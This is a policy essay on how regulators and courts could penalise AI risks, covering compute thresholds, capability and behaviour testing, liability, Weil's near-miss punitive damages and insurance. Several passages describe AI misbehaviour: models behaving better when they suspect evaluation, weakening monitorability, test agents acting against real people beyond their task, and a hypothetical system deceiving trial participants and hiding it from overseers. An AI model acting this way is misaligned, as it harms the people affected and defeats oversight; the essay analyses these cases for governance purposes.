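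The first is a record of failures. A new system has none, and the European Commission warned in 2019 that authorities should not take a lack of accidents as a sign of low risk. Testing can partly replace the record, but ruling out rare errors takes very many tests. If each patient asks the tool for 1,000 dose recommendations, a 1-in-500 chance that a patient receives a dangerous one means about one dangerous recommendation in 500,000. To show with 95% confidence that the tool is at least that safe, a tester would need to run about 1.5 million realistic cases without a dangerous answer.

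The product may also change after it is tested. All the hammers in a batch have the same weak head until they wear out, but the company can change the insulin tool every week. An update that makes the tool better at conversation might make it worse at arithmetic, and the 1.5 million tests would then apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

Finally, the assessor may not know how people will use the system. This is a minor problem for the insulin tool but a serious one for a general-purpose chatbot. The Safety Gate method starts with the intended user and the foreseeable use, and a chatbot has thousands of foreseeable uses. The method requires the assessor to rate each use separately and take the highest rating, which could miss a system that poses a small risk in each of many uses.

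Deliberate misuse causes a further difficulty because an attacker, unlike an accidental hazard, can keep trying. If a chatbot's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, the probability for that step is 1% for a single attempt but about 87% for someone who makes 200 independent attempts.

### A low risk to 600 million people

The number of people exposed doesn't affect the Safety Gate rating. Under the 2019 guidelines, the rating uses the probability that the scenario happens, and the authority considers the number of products sold when it later decides what to do.

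That division works well enough for hammers, but it could badly understate the risk from AI. If a chatbot had a 1-in-2-million chance of causing each user's death, it would be rated low risk on the grid. With 600 million users, it would kill about 300 people. A penalty scheme that used the grid would need a separate multiplier for reach, or it would put some of the most harmful systems in the lowest band.

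Academic proposals for AI give more weight to exposure. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argue that a draft of the EU's AI Act lacked a clear method for judging risk in concrete situations, because it sorted systems mainly by broad areas of use. They proposed borrowing a framework from climate science. An assessor applying this framework to the insulin tool would consider the hazard (a wrong dose), the exposure (who uses the tool and how often), the vulnerability (patients who live alone, for example) and the response (such as a nurse who checks each dose). The same software could then be rated a high risk in one setting and a low risk in another.

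This is a better list of things to consider, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Vei and colleagues think there is too little data to estimate the probabilities of AI harms, which is partly why they rank harms instead. Regulators have so far relied mostly on substitutes that are easier to measure.

### Computing power as a substitute for danger

The simplest substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

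Computing power is useful to a regulator because it is a single number that the developer knows roughly before training starts, when there is no model to test. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models.

But developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power. In December 2026 Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the most capable models in the world therefore fell below California's threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI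 models, outside regulation.

Over time, a fixed threshold for computing power misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. After about 15 months, the computing power needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

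One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently (IT之家). That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

However, a low threshold also covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would have to oversee many models or raise its threshold over time. Raising the threshold would keep the list manageable, but the regulator would have to lower it to catch every dangerous model, so no fixed threshold can do both for long.

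Even a closer measure of training, such as "pretraining loss", can mislead a regulator about a model's capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for such things as solving problems correctly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Small differences may mean little, because the companies measure loss on different data and the tests varied. Still, a regulator that looked only at pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

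*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power to decide which models need further scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, and basing precautions on the results. The same limit makes sense for penalties. Computing power can help decide who has to run a safety test, but it would be unfair as a severity multiplier. If two developers built equally dangerous models, the more efficient developer would pay a smaller fine because it used less computing power.

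### What a test result can prove

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get it to perform a task. For example, biologists might ask a model to help with the hardest steps in making a dangerous virus and compare its answers with an expert's.

A bad result on a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus establishes a hazard. The risk also depends on how likely the harm is. The European Commission made this distinction in 2019 using the example of a hammer. A broken head can do more damage than a broken grip, but a very weak grip could be the greater risk if it was much more likely to break. For the virus to be made, someone would have to want to make it, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. The test covers only whether the model's help would be good enough.

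A capability test that finds no danger can also mislead, because the testers may not have found the best way to question the model, and later users may connect it to tools or databases that the testers didn't have. Capability tests are therefore better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling one out.

Behaviour tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave, to see what it does. They depend on the model behaving as it would outside the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

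This could make a dangerous model look safe. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the testers will measure this rate:

*0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = about 0.3%*

The true rate in ordinary use would be about 17 times as high, so a regulator that based a fine on the test result would underestimate the potential for harm.

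The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicions, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act the same way. But the testers can't easily tell how much difference the suspicions made. Monitoring is another way to check a model, but it is getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

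Developers can make tests more realistic and, after release, check the results against logs of real use. A penalty scheme could therefore give a clean behaviour test less weight than a clean record in the logs, although an unreleased model has no such logs.

### Estimates from experts

When tests can't measure a risk, a regulator can ask experts to estimate each step toward harm and multiply their estimates, but this also multiplies their disagreements.

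Two experts might estimate the chance that someone uses a model to release a virus by multiplying the probabilities of four steps. If one expert's probability is three times the other's at each step, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 81. That is nearly two rows of the Safety Gate grid, or the difference between a medium risk and a serious one. Both could defend their numbers, because a factor of three is a small disagreement about something that has never happened.

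Forecasts of much simpler things are also uncertain. Kumar and Manning forecast only how many models would pass a known threshold, and the top of their range is about three times the bottom. Predicting how many people will try to misuse those models is harder.

Expert estimates are still useful for comparisons. If both experts think a safeguard would cut the risk by 90%, their disagreement about the total risk matters much less, because either way the safeguard removes most of it. This is a reason to use such models to choose which precautions to require, and to rely on them less when setting the fine.

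### When to regulate first and when to wait

Since judging risk in advance is so difficult, it may seem better to wait for harm and make the company pay. Shavell compared these approaches in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He identified four conditions that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies know more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them, liability is better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
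- **Ability to pay.** If a company couldn't pay for the harm, regulation is better, for the same reason that act-based penalties are.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue successfully, regulation is again better. This can happen when the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.
- **Administrative costs.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, as harm-based penalties are.

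These conditions give different answers for different AI harms:

| | A delivery robot knocks someone over | Hiring software rejects older applicants | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company | The company, if it has looked | The company about the model, the government about weapons |
| Could the company pay? | Usually | Usually | Probably not |
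| Would victims sue successfully? | Often | Rarely | Perhaps, but too late |
| Is it costly to check everyone first? | Yes, if there are many small operators | Yes, if every employer needs an audit | Less so, because few developers make such models |
| Which approach is better? | Mostly liability | Both | Mostly regulation |

The biological weapon is the clearest case. At the US government's value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, 50,000 deaths would come to $710 billion, more than almost any company could pay. The threat of liability would therefore affect the developer little more than if the attack killed 5,000 people.

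Hiring software is the hardest of the three cases. Liability would make use of the company's better information, but suing is difficult, so there is also a case for regulation. The law could account for both by requiring audits and letting companies decide how to fix the problems they find.

In Shavell's comparison, a company's better information is a reason to leave decisions to it, but an AI developer may know little about a new model's dangers because it hasn't tested for them. The developer is in the best position to find out, and whether it does depends partly on how the law treats what it learns.

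### The advantage of not knowing

Many penalty systems impose larger penalties when a company knew about a greater risk, so a company can benefit from knowing less. English courts, for example, treat a company as highly culpable if it ignored safety warnings, but a company that never investigated may not have had any.

A hypothetical developer thinks there is a 30% chance its new model has a dangerous flaw. A £1 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost £6 million. If the developer releases a flawed model, the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. The fine is £20 million if the developer knew about the flaw and £4 million if it didn't.

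If it skips the test, its expected fine is:

*30% × 50% × £4 million = £0.6 million*

If it runs the test and finds the flaw, fixing the model for £6 million is cheaper than risking a 50% chance of a £20 million fine. So the expected cost of testing is:

*£1 million + 30% × £6 million = £2.8 million*

The company saves £2.2 million by not running the test. It would make the same choice even if the test were free, because the expected cost of repairs alone is £1.8 million.

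A regulator could change this in two ways. It could charge £20 million for the flaw whether or not the company knew about it. Or it could make the test compulsory and add a £3 million fine for skipping it, with a 90% chance of catching a company that does:

| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fine for a company that didn't know | £0.6 million | £2.8 million |
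| Same fine whether or not it knew | £3 million | £2.8 million |
| Lower fine, plus a fine for skipping the test | £3.3 million | £2.8 million |

A uniform fine and a duty to test both make testing cheaper than skipping it. But the uniform fine punishes a company that honestly missed a flaw as much as one that released it on purpose. The duty to test keeps that distinction, and its fine can be much smaller because a missing test is easier to detect than a hidden flaw.

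### Making the duty to test work

A company that must run a test may still choose a weak one, or stop as soon as it gets a good result, so the regulator needs a way to check. Under the AI Act's procedural rules, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

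That last power is useful because a developer who could see the questions might fix only the problems they cover. The model could still infer that it is being tested.

Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. The agents had internet access because an attacker would have it too. According to the Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. A law that makes dozens of companies run similar tests should also specify how to contain them, since even a government institute can lose control of one.

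Penalties for concealment are a natural addition. The European Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information, so a false report doesn't guarantee a company lasting protection. But a penalty for hiding test results works only alongside a duty to test, because it can't apply to a company that has no results. On its own, it would even give companies another reason not to test, since they could later get into trouble for withholding the results.

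The lower fine for companies that report their own breaches should also apply to those that report dangers, but a presumption in the Safety Gate rules would have the opposite effect if regulators used it to set fines. The European Commission tells authorities to presume that a risk is serious if the company has said so or has voluntarily recalled the product. This makes sense for issuing a warning, because nobody should have to wait for a calculation when the manufacturer admits the danger. But if the same presumption determined the fine, the honest manufacturer would go straight into the top band, while a competitor that stayed silent could argue about probabilities. An admission should therefore be enough to stop sales, but it shouldn't by itself increase the fine.

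### Fining the risk or fining the missing step

All of this affects what a regulator should penalize. It could fine a company for the level of risk that its system created, or for leaving out a required safety step, such as a test. The two approaches require very different evidence:

| | Fining the level of risk | Fining a missing step |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must prove | How the harm could happen, how bad it would be and how likely it was | That the law required the step and the company didn't take it |
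| Main evidence | Tests, expert estimates and data on how people use the system | The company's records |
| Likely dispute | Whether each probability is right | Whether the rule applied and whether the company did enough |
| What it can miss | Risks that nobody can estimate | Dangers that the required steps don't cover |

In the insulin case, a fine based on the level of risk would depend on the tool's error rate. The regulator might argue that the rate is 1 in 50, a high risk, and the company that it is 1 in 500, a medium one. Both sides would hire experts, and the company would probably have better data. If the law instead required a dosing test before release, the regulator would only have to show that the company never ran it.

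Fining companies only for skipping required steps may make cases easier to prove, but it can be unfair. A company could complete every step, notice an obvious danger that none of them covered, and release the tool anyway without being fined. Another could be fined for skipping a step that made no difference to anyone's safety. Legislators also have to write the steps in advance, and a list of tests for AI models could be out of date within a year.

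A regulator could address most of these problems by using the missing step to establish the breach and a rough grade of potential harm to set the size of the fine, as under the EPA's hazardous-waste grid. The regulator would still have to argue about risk, but an error in the estimate would put the fine in the wrong band rather than determine whether the company was fined at all. A general duty not to release a system that the company knows is dangerous would cover the first company.

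For the worst dangers, the regulator may need to act before it has proof. The European Commission can use its emergency power to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the developer broke the AI Act. A fine should require stronger evidence, but the lower standard is reasonable here because the developer can release the model again if the suspicion proves wrong.

Safety Gate also has a shortcut that might suit AI. Authorities don't have to calculate the risk of a toy for children under three if it has small parts that come loose, or of children's clothing with drawstrings at the neck, because the European Commission lists these features as consistently leading to a serious risk. A similar list for AI might include a companion chatbot for teenagers that has no safeguard for users in crisis, or a model that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon in a required test.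 The regulator would then have to prove only that the product had the listed feature.

Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. The Commission requires well-documented evidence for such features, and toys and clothing have many years of accident records to draw on. Lawsuits and usage logs may eventually provide similar evidence for companion chatbots. For biological weapons, the list would have to rest on expert judgement, because comparable evidence would exist only after attacks had occurred.

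## Penalties for near misses

Although a company can usually pay a fine for skipping a safety test, it usually can't pay for a catastrophe. Once the harm exceeds everything the company owns, the threat of a larger penalty doesn't deter it any further. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging for catastrophic risk earlier, when a smaller accident suggests that things could have gone much worse.

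### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets would treat liability for billions of dollars of damage from its nuclear plant like a liability of $100 million.

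In his model, a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident. If the accident would do harm *H* and the company owns only *A*, the best spending for society differs from the cheapest spending for the company:

*Best for society: minimise x + p(x) × H*

*Cheapest for the company: minimise x + p(x) × A*

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $10 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A safeguard would halve that chance:

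| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company's expected payment | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The company won't spend more than $5 million on a safeguard that is worth $500 million to the public. It will also release the model if it expects to earn more than $10 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

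Shavell finds that the problem is milder if the company is liable only when it has been careless. If a court would accept the safeguard as proof of proper care, buying it would remove the whole expected payment. The company would therefore spend up to $10 million on the safeguard, which is still a small fraction of what it is worth.

Even the largest companies are too small to pay for the worst harms. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to deploy a more destructive virus. It describes a proposal to make AI developers jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Pooling their assets would increase the amount they could pay, but probably not to $16 trillion.

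### Weil's clinical trial

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed that courts use punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability that a company would escape after a catastrophe. If an AI system caused harm that the company could pay for, and that harm was related to a much larger risk, the company would pay for both the harm and the risk.

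His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The participants fall ill and sue. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, and they couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

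Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, puts numbers on the example. Each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

*0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion*

*$2 billion ÷ 100 participants = $20 million each*

Each participant would therefore receive $20.1 million, and the company would pay about $2 billion for a catastrophe that never happened.

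Weil has kept the main idea since then. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a February 2026 talk in which he combined punitive damages with compulsory insurance and strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. A later version of the paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

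### The formula

In the example, every participant loses the same amount in the same way. For other cases, Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the punitive damages for one claimant.
- *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. It is the chance of each uninsurable catastrophe multiplied by its cost, added together.
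- *CP* is that claimant's compensation.
- *CT* is the total expected harm for which the company could pay compensation.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury, or how closely the two move together. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, it is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
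- *EA* is the average of this elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose *N* is $1 billion, *CT* is $200 million, the claimant's compensation is $2 million, and her injury is half as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average injury:

*$1 billion × ($2 million ÷ $200 million) × 0.5 = $5 million*

That is 2.5 times her compensation. If *N* were $50 billion, she would receive $250 million, or 125 times her compensation. The ratio depends on the size of the uninsurable harm relative to the ordinary harm. Her own loss doesn't affect it, because doubling *CP* also doubles *S*.

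The last fraction moves money between claimants without changing the total, provided that *EA* is an average weighted by compensation. Say the clinical-trial system injured some people through simple dosing errors and others through deception, with $100 million of harm to each group. Precautions against deception would do more to prevent a catastrophe:

| Cause of injury | Elasticity | *EP/EA* | Punitive damages if *N* is $1 billion |
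|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing errors | 0.3 | 0.5 | $250 million |
| Deception | 0.9 | 1.5 | $750 million |

Weil defines *CT* as *expected* harm, but he also writes that estimating it is really a matter of how much compensable harm the system actually did. The two amounts can be very different, which makes the formula easy to misapply. If there was a 10% chance that the clinical trial would end in lawsuits, an award of $2 billion gives the company an expected cost of only $200 million. Using the definition literally corrects this. The expected compensable harm is then 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, so each participant's share is ten times as large and the punitive damages come to $20 billion. This has the same effect as dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, but many companies couldn't pay that much.

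### What the company could have known

Under Weil's proposal, *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system, using the information the company had or should have had. An estimate made later could be much higher or lower. In the clinical trial, it might change like this:

| When someone makes the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | *N* |
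|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.2% | $2 billion |
| After the deception comes to light, if the system stayed in use | 4% | $40 billion |
| After the company withdraws the system | About 0 | About $0 |

Only the first estimate matches the decision the penalty is supposed to influence. An award of $40 billion would charge the company for something it couldn't have known, and an award of nothing would let off every company that withdrew its system after an accident. Without the words "should have had", a developer could reduce *N* by not running tests.

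Weil wants evaluators to use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimate of the probability. Jurors would find that hard, since a judge's warning about hindsight made almost no difference in the drawbridge experiment. Weil also considers it an advantage of his approach that the jury will have seen how the system failed. These positions can both be right only if the failure reveals something the company could have learned beforehand, for example by running a test that would have exposed the deception.

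### Can a court estimate the risk?

Weil accepts that *N* is difficult to estimate and suggests testing specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If these were 10% and 2%, the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 0.2%. The sum over the identified routes would be a minimum, because evaluators may have missed some. Weaknesses in the capability and behaviour tests would also affect the award.

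His main defence is that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information. This is fair, but regulators may not need as much precision. A compulsory test that costs $1 million is worthwhile whether it prevents an expected $25 million or $2 billion of harm. But in the clinical trial, two experts whose estimates differed by a factor of 81 would disagree about whether the company owed $2 billion or about $25 million.

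In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil also argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average, because companies respond to the award they expect. That works only if the company can pay the high awards. If a company with $10 billion in assets is equally likely to face an award of $20 billion or nothing, the average award is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion.

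Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that punitive damages would send companies such a vague signal that they might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. He also doubts that courts could easily find smaller harms related to the uninsurable ones.

### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

A developer could respond by preventing only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. It might train its system never to deceive trial participants without fixing whatever made the system deceptive.

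The formula partly guards against this. If the company cuts *CT* from $200 million to $100 million without reducing *N*, each remaining claimant's share doubles. The company saves $100 million in compensation, but its expected punitive damages stay at $1 billion. The elasticities also direct most of the money to injuries whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely.

But if the company eliminates the small accidents, nobody can sue and it pays nothing. Weil admits that his proposal could fail this way. The protection also disappears if a court uses the actual harm for *CT*, because making a lawsuit half as likely then halves the expected punitive damages.

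### Catastrophes without a warning

Some systems might cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the number of near misses limits how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover. If near misses happen 1,000 times as often as the catastrophe, the company has to pay only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost for each one, compared with a tenth if they happen 10 times as often.

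Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies reach a maximum of about $10 billion. If that is also the most a company can pay, the limits are:

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Largest catastrophe for which the company can pay in advance |
|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion |

Even 1,000 near misses wouldn't be enough for a pandemic that cost $16 trillion.

Weil replies that penalties can work even if no near misses happen, because companies will take care if they expect to be sued. He also thinks some near misses are likely, such as a system that scams people to gather resources for a takeover but gets shut down before it succeeds. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring companies to get approval before releasing a system, as drug makers do for new drugs.

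There is another gap, because a civil lawsuit requires a victim. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot's instructions to grow a dangerous virus, and the police arrest him before he releases it. This is a clear near miss, but nobody has been injured, so *CP* and the punitive damages are both zero.

### Courts and the size of the award

American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. Under that limit, the clinical-trial company would pay at most $90 million of the $2 billion. The claimant who should receive $250 million under the formula would get $18 million. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove.

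Weil argues that his proposal fits the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone doesn't deter enough. State legislatures could certainly drop the malice requirement, and state courts could too, although he thinks the courts are unlikely to. He also thinks a statute would give companies fair warning and so might satisfy the Supreme Court. That isn't certain, because the limit on ratios comes from the Constitution and the Court has been concerned with more than warning. Trout regards the proposal as an unprecedented change that would affect all of American tort law.

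### The cost of reporting a near miss

Near-miss damages also give companies a reason to hide near misses. In the clinical trial, admitting what happened would turn a $10 million problem into a $2 billion one. If the deception has a 50% chance of staying secret, silence halves the expected cost. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for not reporting an incident would hardly change that. A court could award more if the company had concealed the near miss, but it would have to double the award just to remove the advantage.

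Ramakrishnan makes a broader version of this objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules could adequately solve this, and he wants government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly before anything goes wrong.

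Weil's definition of *N* answers part of the objection, since a company would owe damages for risks it should have discovered. But a court may have trouble working out what an investigation would have found, and the definition gives a company no reason to report a near miss nobody else has noticed. This seems the most serious practical objection to the proposal, because other developers could learn from near misses if they heard about them.

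### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for a risk before any accident. Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance that scales with the danger of their models' capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the company could deploy the model only if it found an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price the company could afford.

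The main attraction of mandatory insurance is that the insurer has its own money at stake. A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible won't worry about future punitive damages, but it would still have to pay the premium. Companies won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to cover losses they could otherwise leave to the victims. When someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium is for losses they couldn't have paid themselves.

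Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The premium equals the expected claims:

| | Most the company will spend on the safeguard |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $500,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $5 million |
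| Full insurance, and the insurer can't check it | $0 |

If the insurer can check for the safeguard, the company spends up to the safeguard's full value on it. If the insurer can't, the premium is $10 million with or without the safeguard, and the company no longer has its own assets at risk. The premium would still discourage the company from releasing a model that wasn't worth the danger.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that checking will be difficult. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers mostly rely on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Past claims were also an unreliable guide, because attackers kept changing their tactics. Insurers didn't foresee a jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect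 insurers to manage better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, is more optimistic about insurance for catastrophic risks. He would require a few major developers to insure against them, ideally through a specialised insurer they owned jointly. He works for a company that insures AI, so his view calls for some caution. But an insurer covering only a few developers could inspect each of them closely, which most cyber insurers have not done with their clients.

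Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since an insurer has little reason to charge for harm if nobody can make its customer pay. People disagree about how strict that liability should be. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the value of the extra safety.

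Even if insurers price the risk well, a $10 billion policy would cover only about 700 deaths at the US government's current value of $14.2 million each. Trout's 2024 proposal would deal with larger harms by making developers pay the government a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The government has charged nuclear plants a fee for similar protection, but it multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so careful operators paid the same rate as careless ones. A fee based only on computing power would also ignore how careful each developer is.

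### Fines for dangerous acts

A regulator can also impose an act-based fine without waiting for an accident, and the fine can be much smaller than the harm it prevents. Suppose the law requires a safeguard that costs $50 million, and the regulator catches 80% of the companies that leave it out. Any fine above $62.5 million makes it cheaper to obey, whether the catastrophe would cost $100 billion or $16 trillion. Most large developers could pay a fine of that size. The regulator has to know that the safeguard is worth its $50 million cost, but it doesn't need an exact value for *N*.

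Weil objects that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so regulators can't write a list of steps that would ensure safety. Rules that prescribe steps also give a company little reason to look for better methods. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still release models that are too dangerous to be worth releasing.

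| | Near-miss damages | Compulsory insurance | Act-based fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company pay? | After a smaller accident | Before release | When the regulator finds the breach |
| Who estimates the risk? | A jury | An insurer, after a regulator sets the amount of cover | Legislators or a regulator, roughly |
| What can it miss? | Catastrophes with no related accident | Harm above the policy limit | Dangers that the rules don't cover |

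For catastrophic risks, an act-based fine is probably better than near-miss damages or insurance when a useful precaution is already known, because the fine works however large the harm might be. Near-miss damages and insurance have an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work, since both can reward a company for finding out.

### What legislatures have done

No legislature appears to have adopted near-miss damages of the kind Weil proposes. California moved away from liability when its governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, described it as "more of a liability-focused bill" than SB 53, the transparency law that replaced it. SB 53 requires developers to report one type of near miss, dangerous deception by a model, but the penalty is for failing to report it. A developer that reports the incident owes nothing under SB 53 for creating the risk.

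Outside AI, fines for near misses are ordinary, since English workplace law and the EPA's hazardous-waste policy both penalise risks that hurt nobody.

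## Choosing the numbers: how tiers and multipliers can be calibrated

A regulator that fines a company for leaving out a safety test has to decide whether the starting amount is €1 million or €100 million. It can work down from the legal maximum, work up from the monetary value of the harm, follow the fines in past cases, or ask experts or the public, but none of these methods gives it every number it needs.

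### Down from the maximum or up from the harm

European data-protection authorities set the starting amount of a fine as a percentage of the legal maximum, such as 10–20% for a medium breach. This is easy to apply and keeps the starting amount within the law. The percentages are a policy choice, and Data Protection Report's *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022) notes that the draft guidelines kept them "under continuous review".

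A starting amount set as a percentage of the maximum penalty is only as sensible as that maximum. Under the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, a medium breach by a company with a turnover of €20 billion would start at 10% to 20% of the maximum, or €60 million to €120 million. Under California's $1 million maximum, the same percentages come to $100,000 to $200,000. If the breach does the same harm in both places, at least one of these amounts must be a poor measure of that harm.

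Dividing the harm by the chance of punishment avoids this problem, because the maximum fine is applied only at the end of the calculation. A regulator can also use this method to tell when a fine is too small to deter anyone. But it has to put a monetary value on the harm and estimate how many breaches it misses, and for many AI harms it would be guessing at both.

### Learning from past cases

When the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote the federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, it had many past sentences to learn from. According to its *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025), the Commission used summary reports of some 40,000 convictions and a sample of 10,000 detailed reports to estimate the average time served for each type of crime and to identify the facts that had affected sentences, such as whether a robber had injured someone.

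This also helped with a disagreement between people who wanted sentences to match what offenders deserved and people who wanted the sentences that would best control crime. Neither theory produced exact numbers, so both sides had a reason to accept distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over many years.

But if past penalties were too lenient or too harsh, new ones based on their average will repeat the mistake. The Commission found that courts had punished economic crime less severely than comparable conduct, often with probation, so it deliberately made those sentences tougher. An AI regulator that based its penalties on data-protection fines would also have to ask whether those fines had been too low.

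The greater difficulty is that there are hardly any AI cases to base the numbers on. A regulator could borrow from workplace fines for injuries and data-protection fines for lost privacy, then correct the numbers as its own cases came in. The Commission similarly planned to refine its guidelines by studying when and why judges departed from them.

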